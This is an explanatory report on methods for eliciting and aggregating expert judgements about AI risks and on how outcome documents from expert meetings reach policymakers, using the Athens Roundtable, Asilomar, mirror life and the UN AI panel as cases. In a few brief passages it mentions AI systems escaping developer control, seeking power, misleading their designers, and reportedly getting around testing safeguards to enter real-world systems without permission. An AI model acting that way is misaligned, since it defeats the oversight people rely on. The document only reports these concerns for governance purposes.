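Sometimes organisers want an estimate, such as how many incidents to expect or how soon something will happen. A single figure hides how unsure the expert is, and when people give a range they usually make it too narrow. The IDEA protocol addresses both problems through the format of its questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), participants answer each question privately before and after the group discussion.

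Each question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Suppose an organiser asks how many governments will report a serious cyberattack run mainly by AI agents in a given year. In this invented example, an expert answers 4, 20, 8 and 60%. Another expert may have given a 90% range, so the two cannot be compared directly. The facilitator therefore stretches or shrinks every range to the same level, usually 80%:

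- Adjusted low = best − (best − low) × 80 ÷ confidence = 8 − 4 × 80/60 ≈ 2.7
- Adjusted high = best + (high − best) × 80 ÷ confidence = 8 + 12 × 80/60 = 24

The expert sees the new range of 2.7 to 24 before the second round and can change it if it doesn't match what they believe. Experts are asked for a confidence level, even though it is then converted, because earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they have to choose the level themselves. The conversion is crude. It assumes that uncertainty grows linearly, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative count, which the facilitator has to cut off.

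Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2016 with 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, on matters such as sea temperature, coral bleaching and fish catches. Seventy-six people in eight randomly assigned groups answered them, and the researchers later checked the answers against measurements. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' answers, and the judgements improved further after members discussed them and made a second estimate. Of the 76 participants, 58 stayed for the second round. The researchers found no clear sign that professional or demographic background explained who did well in the first round. The exercise took about five weeks and nobody had to travel.

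The discussion helped partly because it exposed simple mistakes. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count on a short survey tow at one reef. One participant had answered 60 after confusing the starfish count with the percentage of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6. Another had placed the reef near the wrong town. The true figure was 0.14. Experts on AI can misread a question just as easily, especially if it contains words such as "autonomous" or "catastrophic", and an organiser who collects only one round of scores won't find out.

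The results may not fully carry over to AI. The reef questions had answers within months, and long-running monitoring programmes supplied data on many of them. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, the protocol has also helped groups predict which research findings will replicate, but those predictions could be checked too. Experts asked about a danger that has never occurred have no record to reason from, and nobody can yet check their estimates.

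Horizon scanners usually follow the protocol's sequence but leave out its four-part question. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored candidate issues before and after a discussion. They tried to agree on what technical terms meant but did not try to agree on the scores.

### Turning scores into a ranking

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes two ways to combine judgements. In behavioural aggregation, the group talks until it agrees on an answer, while in mathematical aggregation, a formula produces the answer. Hemming and colleagues criticise guidelines that tell expert groups to reach consensus without explaining how, since a group can reach agreement because some members give up. A formula removes the pressure to agree, but the organiser still has to choose which formula to use.

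The table below uses invented figures. Five experts score four issues out of 100. The number in brackets is the issue's rank for that expert.

| Issue | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Mean score | Median score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice in minority languages | 60 (3) | 62 (3) | 58 (2) | 65 (1) | 60 (1) | 61 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Shopping agents that fix prices | 70 (2) | 75 (2) | 68 (1) | 30 (3) | 32 (3) | 55 | 68 | 2.2 |
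| An agent that escapes its developer's control | 95 (1) | 90 (1) | 50 (3) | 10 (4) | 5 (4) | 50 | 50 | 2.6 |
| Courts flooded with AI-written filings | 50 (4) | 55 (4) | 45 (4) | 48 (2) | 52 (2) | 50 | 50 | 3.2 |

Medical advice has the highest mean score, but price-fixing has the highest median (the middle score when all five are put in order) because three of the five experts scored it at 68 or more. If experts D and E had given price-fixing zero, its median would still be 68, but its mean would have dropped from 55 to 42.6. The median therefore limits the effect of one or two hostile scorers, but it also hides how strongly a minority objects. When ranks are used instead of scores, medical advice narrowly comes first again.

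The escaped agent and the flooded courts both have a mean and median of 50. Nobody feels strongly about the courts, but two experts consider the escaped agent the most serious of the four issues and two consider it the least serious. If the organiser has room for only two issues, all three rules would exclude the escaped agent, and the final list would not show that 40% of the panel had ranked it first.

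Organisers can detect this in advance by publishing the spread of scores beside the average, here 5 to 95 against 45 to 55. They can also calculate Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank the same items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The five invented experts score about 0.17, so any single ranking of these issues represents them badly. It also makes sense to reserve discussion time for the issue with the widest split. Sometimes the split closes because two people had misunderstood the summary. If it doesn't close, the organiser can report the issue as disputed.

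Organisers can also give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. A review of 73 studies found that this can improve group estimates further. However, it requires good test questions, and in AI it would be hard to show that experts who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores are also good at judging the danger of a new kind of failure.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

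The most ambitious recent attempt to rank AI risks relied only on questionnaires. Saeri and colleagues accepted people who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but of the 211 whose region the researchers recorded, 79% were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Nine participants worked for frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data or the analysis.

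In the first round, in September 2025, participants marked which of 24 risks they knew about and judged the severity of only those. They could add written reasons. In October they received charts of the group's answers, the anonymous comments and summaries of the comments that a language model had helped to write, and they could revise their answers. The researchers repeated this in November. To save participants time in such a long survey, the researchers filled in the later questionnaires with each person's earlier answers, but this also made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest choice.

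The researchers defined each of the five levels of harm separately for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
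| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Participants divided their points among these levels for two scenarios over the five years to 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these:

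| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
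| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Five of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%.

The intervals show roughly how far the panel's average of 21.5% might have moved if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar people. The true chance of catastrophe could still lie outside the range of 16.9% to 26.4%, since the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

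Mean severity should also be read with care. It is the sum of each level's number multiplied by the probability assigned to that level. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 therefore gets the same mean, 3, as one who puts 50 on negligible and 50 on catastrophic. The calculation also treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, although the first is far larger in deaths. For an official who worries mainly about the worst outcomes, the column for catastrophe is more useful.

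The fall from 21.5% to 12% between the two scenarios doesn't measure what any particular policy would achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, because a specific figure might have anchored the experts' answers. One expert may therefore have pictured an international licensing system, while another pictured a few voluntary tests.

The order changed when all 272 experts could see every risk and choose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8%, power centralisation by 23.5%, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale by 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Specialists had judged severity in their own fields, whereas all the experts voted on the top concerns, so the difference may come from the question, the voters or both.

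For most risks, the panel also rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated the information, finance and national security sectors as the most exposed. The researchers defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median, with a minimum share on the median itself. That share is given as over 60% in the paper's methods section but over 50% in a supplement. For severity, they set no such threshold and published the spread of the group's probabilities, which suits a subject on which experts differed most about the worst outcomes.

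### Whether the probabilities fit together

If eighteen catastrophes each have a 10% or greater chance of happening within five years, the chance that at least one happens is between 10% and 100%, depending on how much the risks overlap.

Take the 18 risks at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that none occurs is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, times 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

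0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.150 × 0.735 ≈ 0.11

The chance of at least one is then about 89%, or about 93% using the higher published figures for the five leading risks.

If the risks overlap completely, the most likely catastrophe happens whenever a less likely one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then the largest single figure, 21.5%. This is the lowest possible figure for an expert with consistent beliefs, because anyone who gives dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe must give at least that chance to a catastrophe of some kind.

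The panel's actual view lies somewhere between those limits, but the survey cannot show where because it did not ask about the joint probability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They think the outcomes are probably correlated, and they warn against reading the results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe. A lot of overlap is likely, because some of the 24 categories describe causes and others describe events, so one disaster may count under several. If criminals used AI to design a pathogen, the event would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. It could also count under competitive dynamics if the developer had released the system too early because of a race with a rival, and under governance failure if regulators had missed it.

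A rough middle case treats the risks within each of the taxonomy's seven broad domains as fully overlapping, and the domains as independent of each other. With the highest figure in the table above for each of the four domains that have one, and 5% for each of the other three, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 62%. This result depends heavily on the assumed overlap, which nobody asked the experts about.

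The calculation shows that readers cannot add up the list, and that those who rated dangerous capabilities, as a group, implicitly put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at one in five or more. It doesn't show that the experts contradicted themselves, because different people rated different risks and perhaps no one holds all 24 beliefs. One in five is a startling estimate for so short a period, and there are reasons to suspect it is too high. Worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may be especially concerned about their own field, and that in earlier research domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their definition required hundreds of millions of deaths, so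 the figures are not directly comparable.

This caution can get lost in summaries for the public. MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a heading that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", and attributes the figure to experts' judgement only in the text underneath. It also points out that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. The frameworks Saeri and colleagues cite include American guidelines for dams. Engineers can draw on many past dam failures when estimating risk, whereas the AI figure is an average of opinions.

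Also asking participants for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens by 2030 would have removed most of the difficulty. Organisers who ask for probabilities on a list of risks should include this question, and should show participants the sum that their separate answers imply before they revise.

### Deaths and dollars in one threshold

The definition of catastrophe causes a second problem. An outcome reached the top level if it killed more than one million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. Treating the two main thresholds as equally serious values a life at $100,000, which few governments would accept. An AI-driven fraud wave that cost just over $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, as would a pandemic that killed two million people.

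The financial threshold for level 5 is also easier to reach. The researchers set it at $10 billion in pilot tests with six experts, then raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that in a year. Losses of $20 billion a year would still reach level 5 if a participant added them up over the five years. One anonymous expert who commented on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep its cost below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations, and expected at least 100 deaths over the period. Deaths alone would put that forecast near the bottom of level 4, but the accumulated cost raises it to level 5. It is unknown whether many participants reasoned this way.

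This probably explains how the experts could give inequality, or environmental harm from data centres, a chance of catastrophe above 10%, as they did weapons. Their answers can still be right, since a $100 billion loss is a serious harm. But an official preparing for mass casualties cannot use the 18-risk figure as it stands, because it doesn't show how much probability the experts assigned to deaths.

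Raising the limit also left a gap in the scale. Level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers disclosed this but decided against a sixth level because it would lengthen an already long questionnaire. They also acknowledge that the harms grouped at the top level are not equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Organisers who want a shorter survey could ask only about deaths and financial losses, and report each separately.

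### A scan of military AI

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) was a much smaller study, with 33 participants, and its search was more open. It used the IDEA sequence to look for ethical problems that could arise when armed forces use AI to enhance soldiers' abilities. The participants came from eight countries and included philosophers, neuroscientists and military specialists. About 79% were from the humanities and social sciences.

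The organisers asked for issues at a specific level of detail. "Artificial general intelligence" was too broad, but joint human-AI decisions about choosing targets were about right. After merging duplicates, they had 62 issues. Each participant scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 without repeating a score, so they had to choose between issues they might otherwise have tied.

To make the scores comparable, the organisers converted them to z-scores by subtracting each participant's average from their scores and dividing the results by the spread of that participant's scores. Someone who scores everything between 600 and 900 then counts as much as someone who uses the whole scale. Hereth and colleagues add that this keeps outliers from having a strong influence. The conversion helps with people who score generously or harshly, but an average of z-scores can still hide a split among participants,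 just as an average of raw scores can.

For each shortlisted issue the organisers assigned at least two "cynics", who researched it in depth before the meeting and had not proposed it themselves. Twenty of the 33 participants then met in Boston in June 2022. They settled the final 12 issues by consensus, which departs from the protocol's usual practice of letting private scores decide. The paper is also unclear about the shortlist, which has 20 issues in the introduction and 12 in the methods section. Having ranked the final issues anonymously, the group chose not to publish the order, to avoid "a false sense of precision", and sorted them by when they would matter most:

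- Three within five years, including training for soldiers who rely on AI advice.
- Five in five to ten years, including pressure on soldiers to accept enhancement, and AI in war games.
- Four after more than ten years, including the hacking of brain implants, and who is responsible for a decision when several brains are linked.

Many participants arrived assuming that AI would only advise and that a human would always decide, and a questionnaire might have recorded only that assumption. Discussion at the workshop led some of them to relax it for uses such as logistics, where they saw no pressing moral objection to leaving the decision to a machine.

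The scan's weaknesses are partly practical. The organisers began with equal numbers of men and women, but 70% of the men accepted and only 45% of the women did, and men made up about 73% of the group. The paper appeared in December 2025, three and a half years after the workshop, when most of the "under five years" period had passed. A scan of a fast-moving technology loses much of its value in that time. The organisers could have released the list of issues within weeks and the ethical analysis later.

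### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

Some questions, such as whether Europe should regulate computing power, have no correct answer for experts to converge on. For these, researchers use a policy Delphi, a variant from about 1970 designed to bring out the range of positions and the reasons behind them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports on one about European AI governance, run in 2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 responded. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, with 12 answering both. Most were academics, policymakers or think-tank and NGO staff. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the panel's strong opposition to relying on industry self-regulation is not surprising.

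Participants rated both how likely and how desirable each statement about the future was, a method other organisers could copy. For example, 86% thought strong global instruments for governing AI by the end of the decade were desirable, but only 28% thought they were likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap, and found a similar one for citizen participation. A single score for "importance" would have mixed the two judgements, and an official reading it could not have told whether experts thought a policy was a bad idea or a good one that was unlikely to happen.

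Their measure of consensus is less convincing. They counted a result as high consensus if the shares of neighbouring answers added up to more than 80%. On whether governments would severely restrict ever larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, and this counted as high consensus even though half of those people had not taken a side. With 22 respondents, one changed answer also moves a result by more than four percentage points, enough to shift a statement from one category to another.

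The researchers dropped ranking questions after the first round because participants found many options equally important. Citizen participation had come last in the ranking of governance priorities, yet several people praised it in their written comments. One explained that it first needed institutions through which it could have an effect. Participants gave similar estimates of AI's overall risk, but their comments showed that some were thinking of near-term effects on society and others of the long-term danger to human survival.

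The exercise was closer to a pair of linked surveys than to a Delphi study in two respects. Participants did not see the first round's full results, and newcomers could join the second round. Ojanen and colleagues made these choices to collect more viewpoints, which fits the aim of a policy Delphi. As a result, though, nobody can tell whether people who disagreed at the start would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons.

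## Writing the outcome and passing it to those who can act

A list of risks reduces those risks only if someone who controls money, laws or laboratories acts on it. Conveners can make that more likely by choosing a suitable kind of document to publish and by making arrangements with its recipients before the meeting.

### Five kinds of document

None of the usual outcome documents is legally binding. They differ in whose reputation is at stake, how disagreement is handled, and how long it takes to agree on the text.

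| Document | Who stands behind it | How dissent appears | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed notes | The organiser, for accuracy only | "Some participants thought", without names and usually without numbers | Days or weeks |
| Chair's summary | The chair | Only if the chair mentions it | Hours or days |
| Multi-author paper | Its authors | Dissenters drop out or reply elsewhere | Months |
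| Consensus statement | Its signatories | Dissenters don't sign, and readers rarely learn who refused | Days for a small group, months for a large one |
| Recommendations to a named body | The group that makes them | Reservations or a minority opinion, if the group's rules allow them | Months to a year |

The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) is an example of unattributed notes. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser chaired a single roundtable on organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and the government published the participants' "combined views" but said they were not its policy. This lets officials hear advice without having to defend it. But because the views are combined, a reader can't tell what everybody thought from what one confident expert said.

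A chair's summary has a similar weakness, but one person is responsible for it. In *Conference Conclusions*, Rousopoulos (2025) gave his own account, as president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, of a two-day AI conference at the House of Commons. A member who disagreed is not represented in the text, but has not signed it either.

Consensus statements show who supported them but leave out objections. A participant who objects to a clause can refuse to sign or persuade the others to soften it, and readers of the published version see neither. Organisers can avoid this by holding an anonymous vote on each recommendation and printing the result beside it. "Supported by 19 of 24" takes little space and gives an official more information than "participants broadly agreed".

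### Wider support, vaguer wording

If each member of a group independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given sentence, the chance that everyone accepts it is about 60% for a group of ten (0.95¹⁰) and about 2% for a group of 76. Real groups do better because their members bargain, but much of the bargaining consists of making the sentence easier to accept.

Small groups can therefore be blunt. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a two-day meeting in Beijing where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others agreed on a statement. The statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, rules out AI systems that seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers about such abilities. It refers to cyberattacks that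 cause "serious financial losses" but does not define the phrase.

Governments have more to lose from precise wording. In September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution and companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, but no signatory commits to passing a law that would make the testing mandatory.

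Large groups can be precise about procedure. States that would never agree on which AI capabilities to ban may still agree on how many people should sit on a panel and when it should report. The UN case below is an example.

### The Athens Roundtable and its two texts

The Athens Roundtable, despite its name, met in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society organised it in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, and more than 140 people came from government, industry, universities and civil society. After a morning of panels, two closed sessions ran for several hours under the Chatham House rule. In one, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed unacceptable risks, and in the other, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious incidents. The Future Society's staff transcribed and anonymised the discussions, then analysed them with a software platform called deliberAIde.

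Both published texts disclaim consensus. They list ideas that "gathered notable support", a standard low enough to allow specific proposals. However, neither text gives the number of supporters for any idea.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups the proposed red lines into seven areas: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses, and human rights. Some of the proposals are close to rules a legislator could use, such as that no AI system should be able to launch a nuclear weapon by itself, that a human should confirm every lethal engagement, and that no AI system should decide a criminal sentence.

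Other proposals are much looser. Participants discussed barring the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" if these could shift beliefs at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users. The text suggests testing for manipulation with controlled studies that compare people working alone, people helped by AI, and AI working alone, but it doesn't state how large an effect would bar a release. Participants also wanted thresholds that would automatically slow or stop development when capabilities jump, but these are "yet to be defined". A proposed rule against generating any protein sequence or molecular structure that somebody could use in a weapon is specific but probably too broad. Read strictly, it would stop a good deal of ordinary drug research.

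Officials will find The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* easier to use because it sorts its recommendations by who should carry them out. It recommends that governments require reports of severe incidents, make the reporting of near misses voluntary, and void non-disclosure agreements that stop staff from reporting hazards. Regulators should run practice exercises with companies. Frontier AI companies should adopt accident-prevention policies like those in other hazardous industries and install "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. The international network of AI safety institutes should help write common reporting standards.

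The recommendations are addressed to "governments" and name hardly any ministries, bills or deadlines, so nobody in particular will have failed if nothing happens. The red-lines text lists occasions for taking the work further in 2026, including India's AI summit in February, the G7 in June, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July and the G20 in December, but it doesn't specify which decision each meeting should take.

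The texts record disagreement better than most notes do. On autonomous weapons, several participants favoured working through the UN, while others feared that non-democratic states would stall or dilute the result. On incidents, some wanted companies to anticipate harms before release, while others thought such duties speculative and hard to sustain politically. The recommendation printed beneath that dispute supports anticipation, but the text doesn't explain whether the participants or the organiser decided this. The Future Society also added material after the meeting. A passage on child sexual abuse images, listed among the red lines "discussed by participants", mentions a European Commission investigation that began weeks later, in January 2026.

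The organiser also favoured red lines, having helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines three months earlier. It asked participants which risks they believed should never be permitted. Participants could say that red lines were the wrong instrument, but they weren't asked about that.

### What followed the Athens Roundtable

Much of the follow-up has been more meetings and papers, many involving the same organisation. By the end of December, The Future Society was calling for a US national database of AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). It published its summaries of the roundtable in February 2026. That month, AI Safety Connect held a workshop in New Delhi under the same title as the red-lines session, and The Future Society ran another at a conference of the International Association for Safe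 and Ethical AI. It concluded that enforceable red lines need agreed thresholds, ways to verify compliance and a coalition of governments.

The work on incidents became more concrete. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a report in which The Future Society sets out six pillars for handling cross-border incidents. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), Gomez, Ball and colleagues found that no operational criteria existed for deciding when a country should raise an AI incident with others, and proposed a framework for making that decision. One of the six researchers worked at The Future Society.

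In their Call of 21 September 2026, the leaders asked for independent evaluation before release, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. These requests resemble what participants proposed in London, but the Call doesn't mention the roundtable, and many other groups had made similar proposals. The leaders said they were acting because of recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) connects this to a well-publicised breach in July of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

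The incidents probably influenced the leaders more than any expert meeting did. Meetings like the one in London may still have helped, because specialists had already worked out proposals when the leaders wanted something to ask for. By 6 November, according to The Future Society's *Research and insights*, thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed the Call, and the organisation had five practical steps ready for them. The red-lines session has had fewer visible results so far, since the Call doesn't prohibit any use or capability of AI.

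### Asilomar and the American research guidelines

In July 1974, eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter about the new technique of joining genes from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, called for an international meeting, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH set up the committee that autumn.

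The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants voted on it the next morning. A handful opposed it, including well-known scientists.

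The NIH committee met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the agency issued guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. According to ORF Middle East, the conference influenced the NIH's rules and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

A funder acted on this warning, and biologists who broke the rules could lose the grants on which their careers depended. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work yet, that their leaders knew one another, and that the scientists asking for a pause would have to observe it themselves. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although these generally followed them. Frontier AI developers are mostly in the same position as those companies, because no public funder can make them stop by withholding a grant.

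### The warning about mirror life

Most of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems and predators might fail to recognise it, and many medicines might not work against it. No one has made one. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, lists earlier warnings that mirror organisms could be dangerous, including a letter in *Science* in 1992 and an article in *WIRED* in 2010. Neither led to any restriction.

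The third attempt went further. In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" (quoted by the campaign site GMWatch) and that funders refuse to support it. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 299-page technical report accompanied the article, and several members of the group had earlier regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal. The group estimated that the capability was at least a decade away.

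The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported in January that some researchers questioned calling for a moratorium before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or a threat. The multi-author paper leaves out their views, so officials have to look for them elsewhere.

Over the following months, the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, among others, held meetings. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders confirmed they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or told grantees that their work should avoid enabling it. The British funding agency UKRI responded more mildly, only adding mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to draft policy recommendations.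 *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit NTI, proposes using an existing compact among funders to restrict money for high-risk mirror biology.

The strongest official response so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published in July, which prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous categories of biological research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in those categories. The policy grew out of an executive order on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and officials seem to have added mirror life to a rule they were already writing. On 31 July, three days after the policy became public, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks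 of Mirror Life* that governments had not articulated policy responses.

The warning had an effect because the research community was small and able to stop. Scientists who might have built a mirror cell said publicly that they would rather not, which made it easier for funders to refuse support and harder for others to dismiss the warning as alarmism. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund also continued to support them, helping to pay for a workshop and providing the secretariat for the Carnegie group. Without such an organisation, a published warning depends on busy scientists finding time to repeat it.

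The American rule applies only to federal money, so it does not cover a privately financed laboratory or a foreign one that takes no US grants. For this reason, RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) proposes a global effort that includes competitors of the United States. International discussion has continued, most recently at a conference at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

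### From the UN Advisory Body to resolution 79/325

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report on 19 September 2024. Its seven recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI and a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other interested groups. Three days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to both.

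The Compact's first draft, in April 2024, already contained a panel and a dialogue. The Advisory Body had argued for regular scientific assessment in its interim report the previous December. The same UN office supported both the experts and the negotiations, so ideas could pass from one to the other while both texts were still in draft. An expert group that waited until its final report to share its ideas would have missed the negotiation.

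The Compact left the details to the General Assembly's 2024–25 session, and the Assembly's president asked Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks. On 26 August 2025, about two weeks before the session ended, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, establishing the panel and the dialogue. The panel now publishes its own assessments, and the first full dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's delegate said it was the first time all UN members had gathered for a dedicated meeting on AI governance, according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

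Government sponsors carried this proposal forward, helped by a deadline. But it also required little of anyone, since a panel that assesses evidence and a meeting at which states talk do not restrict what any country or company may do. Along the way, the dialogue was cut from two meetings a year to one, and the resolution did not take up the Advisory Body's other five recommendations. It also limited both new bodies to non-military matters, so their mandate excluded states' use of AI in armed conflict, the second-ranked concern in the Advisory Body's Pulse Check.

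### What to settle before the meeting

Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* compares the long series of expert appeals on AI to "experts screaming into the void". Before sending out invitations, conveners can take steps to make their own findings less likely to be ignored.

Roundtables need a recipient who has agreed to read the result. The NIH committee was set up four months before the Asilomar conference, and its members knew that the statement was coming. A recipient's agreement to reply in writing is more useful than a minister's opening speech. If nobody wants the findings, the organisers should consider whether to hold the meeting yet.

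Organisers also need a decision that the findings can inform, such as which tests a safety institute will run next year or whether a funder will add a condition to its grants. A general question like "Should we worry about AI agents?" is too broad. Participants who know the decision can also judge how much detail to supply. The American policy on high-risk biology suggests that organisers should look for rules that officials are already drafting, because adding a sentence to an existing draft is far easier than starting a new rule.

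A trigger, an event that obliges the recipient to act or at least to reconsider, is harder to design. One example is two developers independently reporting the same failure. Participants can agree on a trigger while still disagreeing about how likely the event is, so triggers suit the disputed items on a list. Chatham House argues that institutions can prepare crisis protocols and activate them without waiting for consensus between states. Triggers fail, however, when the warning and the disaster come at the same time. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports RAND's view that mirror life offers few reliable early signs and that by the first successful experiment it might already be too late. For such dangers, the group has to recommend action now and say openly that the evidence is weak.

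Finally, organisers should set a date for follow-up. For the UN negotiators, that date was the end of the Assembly's session. A think tank can set one by promising to publish, twelve months later, what happened to each recommendation, including those the recipient rejected. A roundtable on failures of AI agents might agree a schedule with a national safety institute. The institute would receive the ranked list in March, choose its new tests from it by June, and report publicly the following March. It would also reopen any disputed item if a specified incident occurred.

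### Whether experts decide too early

Critics have long argued that Asilomar settled in private what the public should have decided. The organisers confined the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Most participants were scientists with an interest in continuing the work. By the time elected politicians took up the subject, they were largely discussing how to do the research safely rather than whether to do it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. Congress considered several bills in the following years but passed none, so the guidelines, written largely with scientists' advice, remained the main American rules.

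The charge applies to newer meetings too. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an American workshop of more than 125 people that turned from whether such work should ever occur to how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside it, the same shift for which critics blame Asilomar. The mirror-life scientists have the opposite problem, because they want to rule out a line of research that few people outside specialist circles have heard of. A prohibition can therefore reach official policy through a footnote without much public debate.

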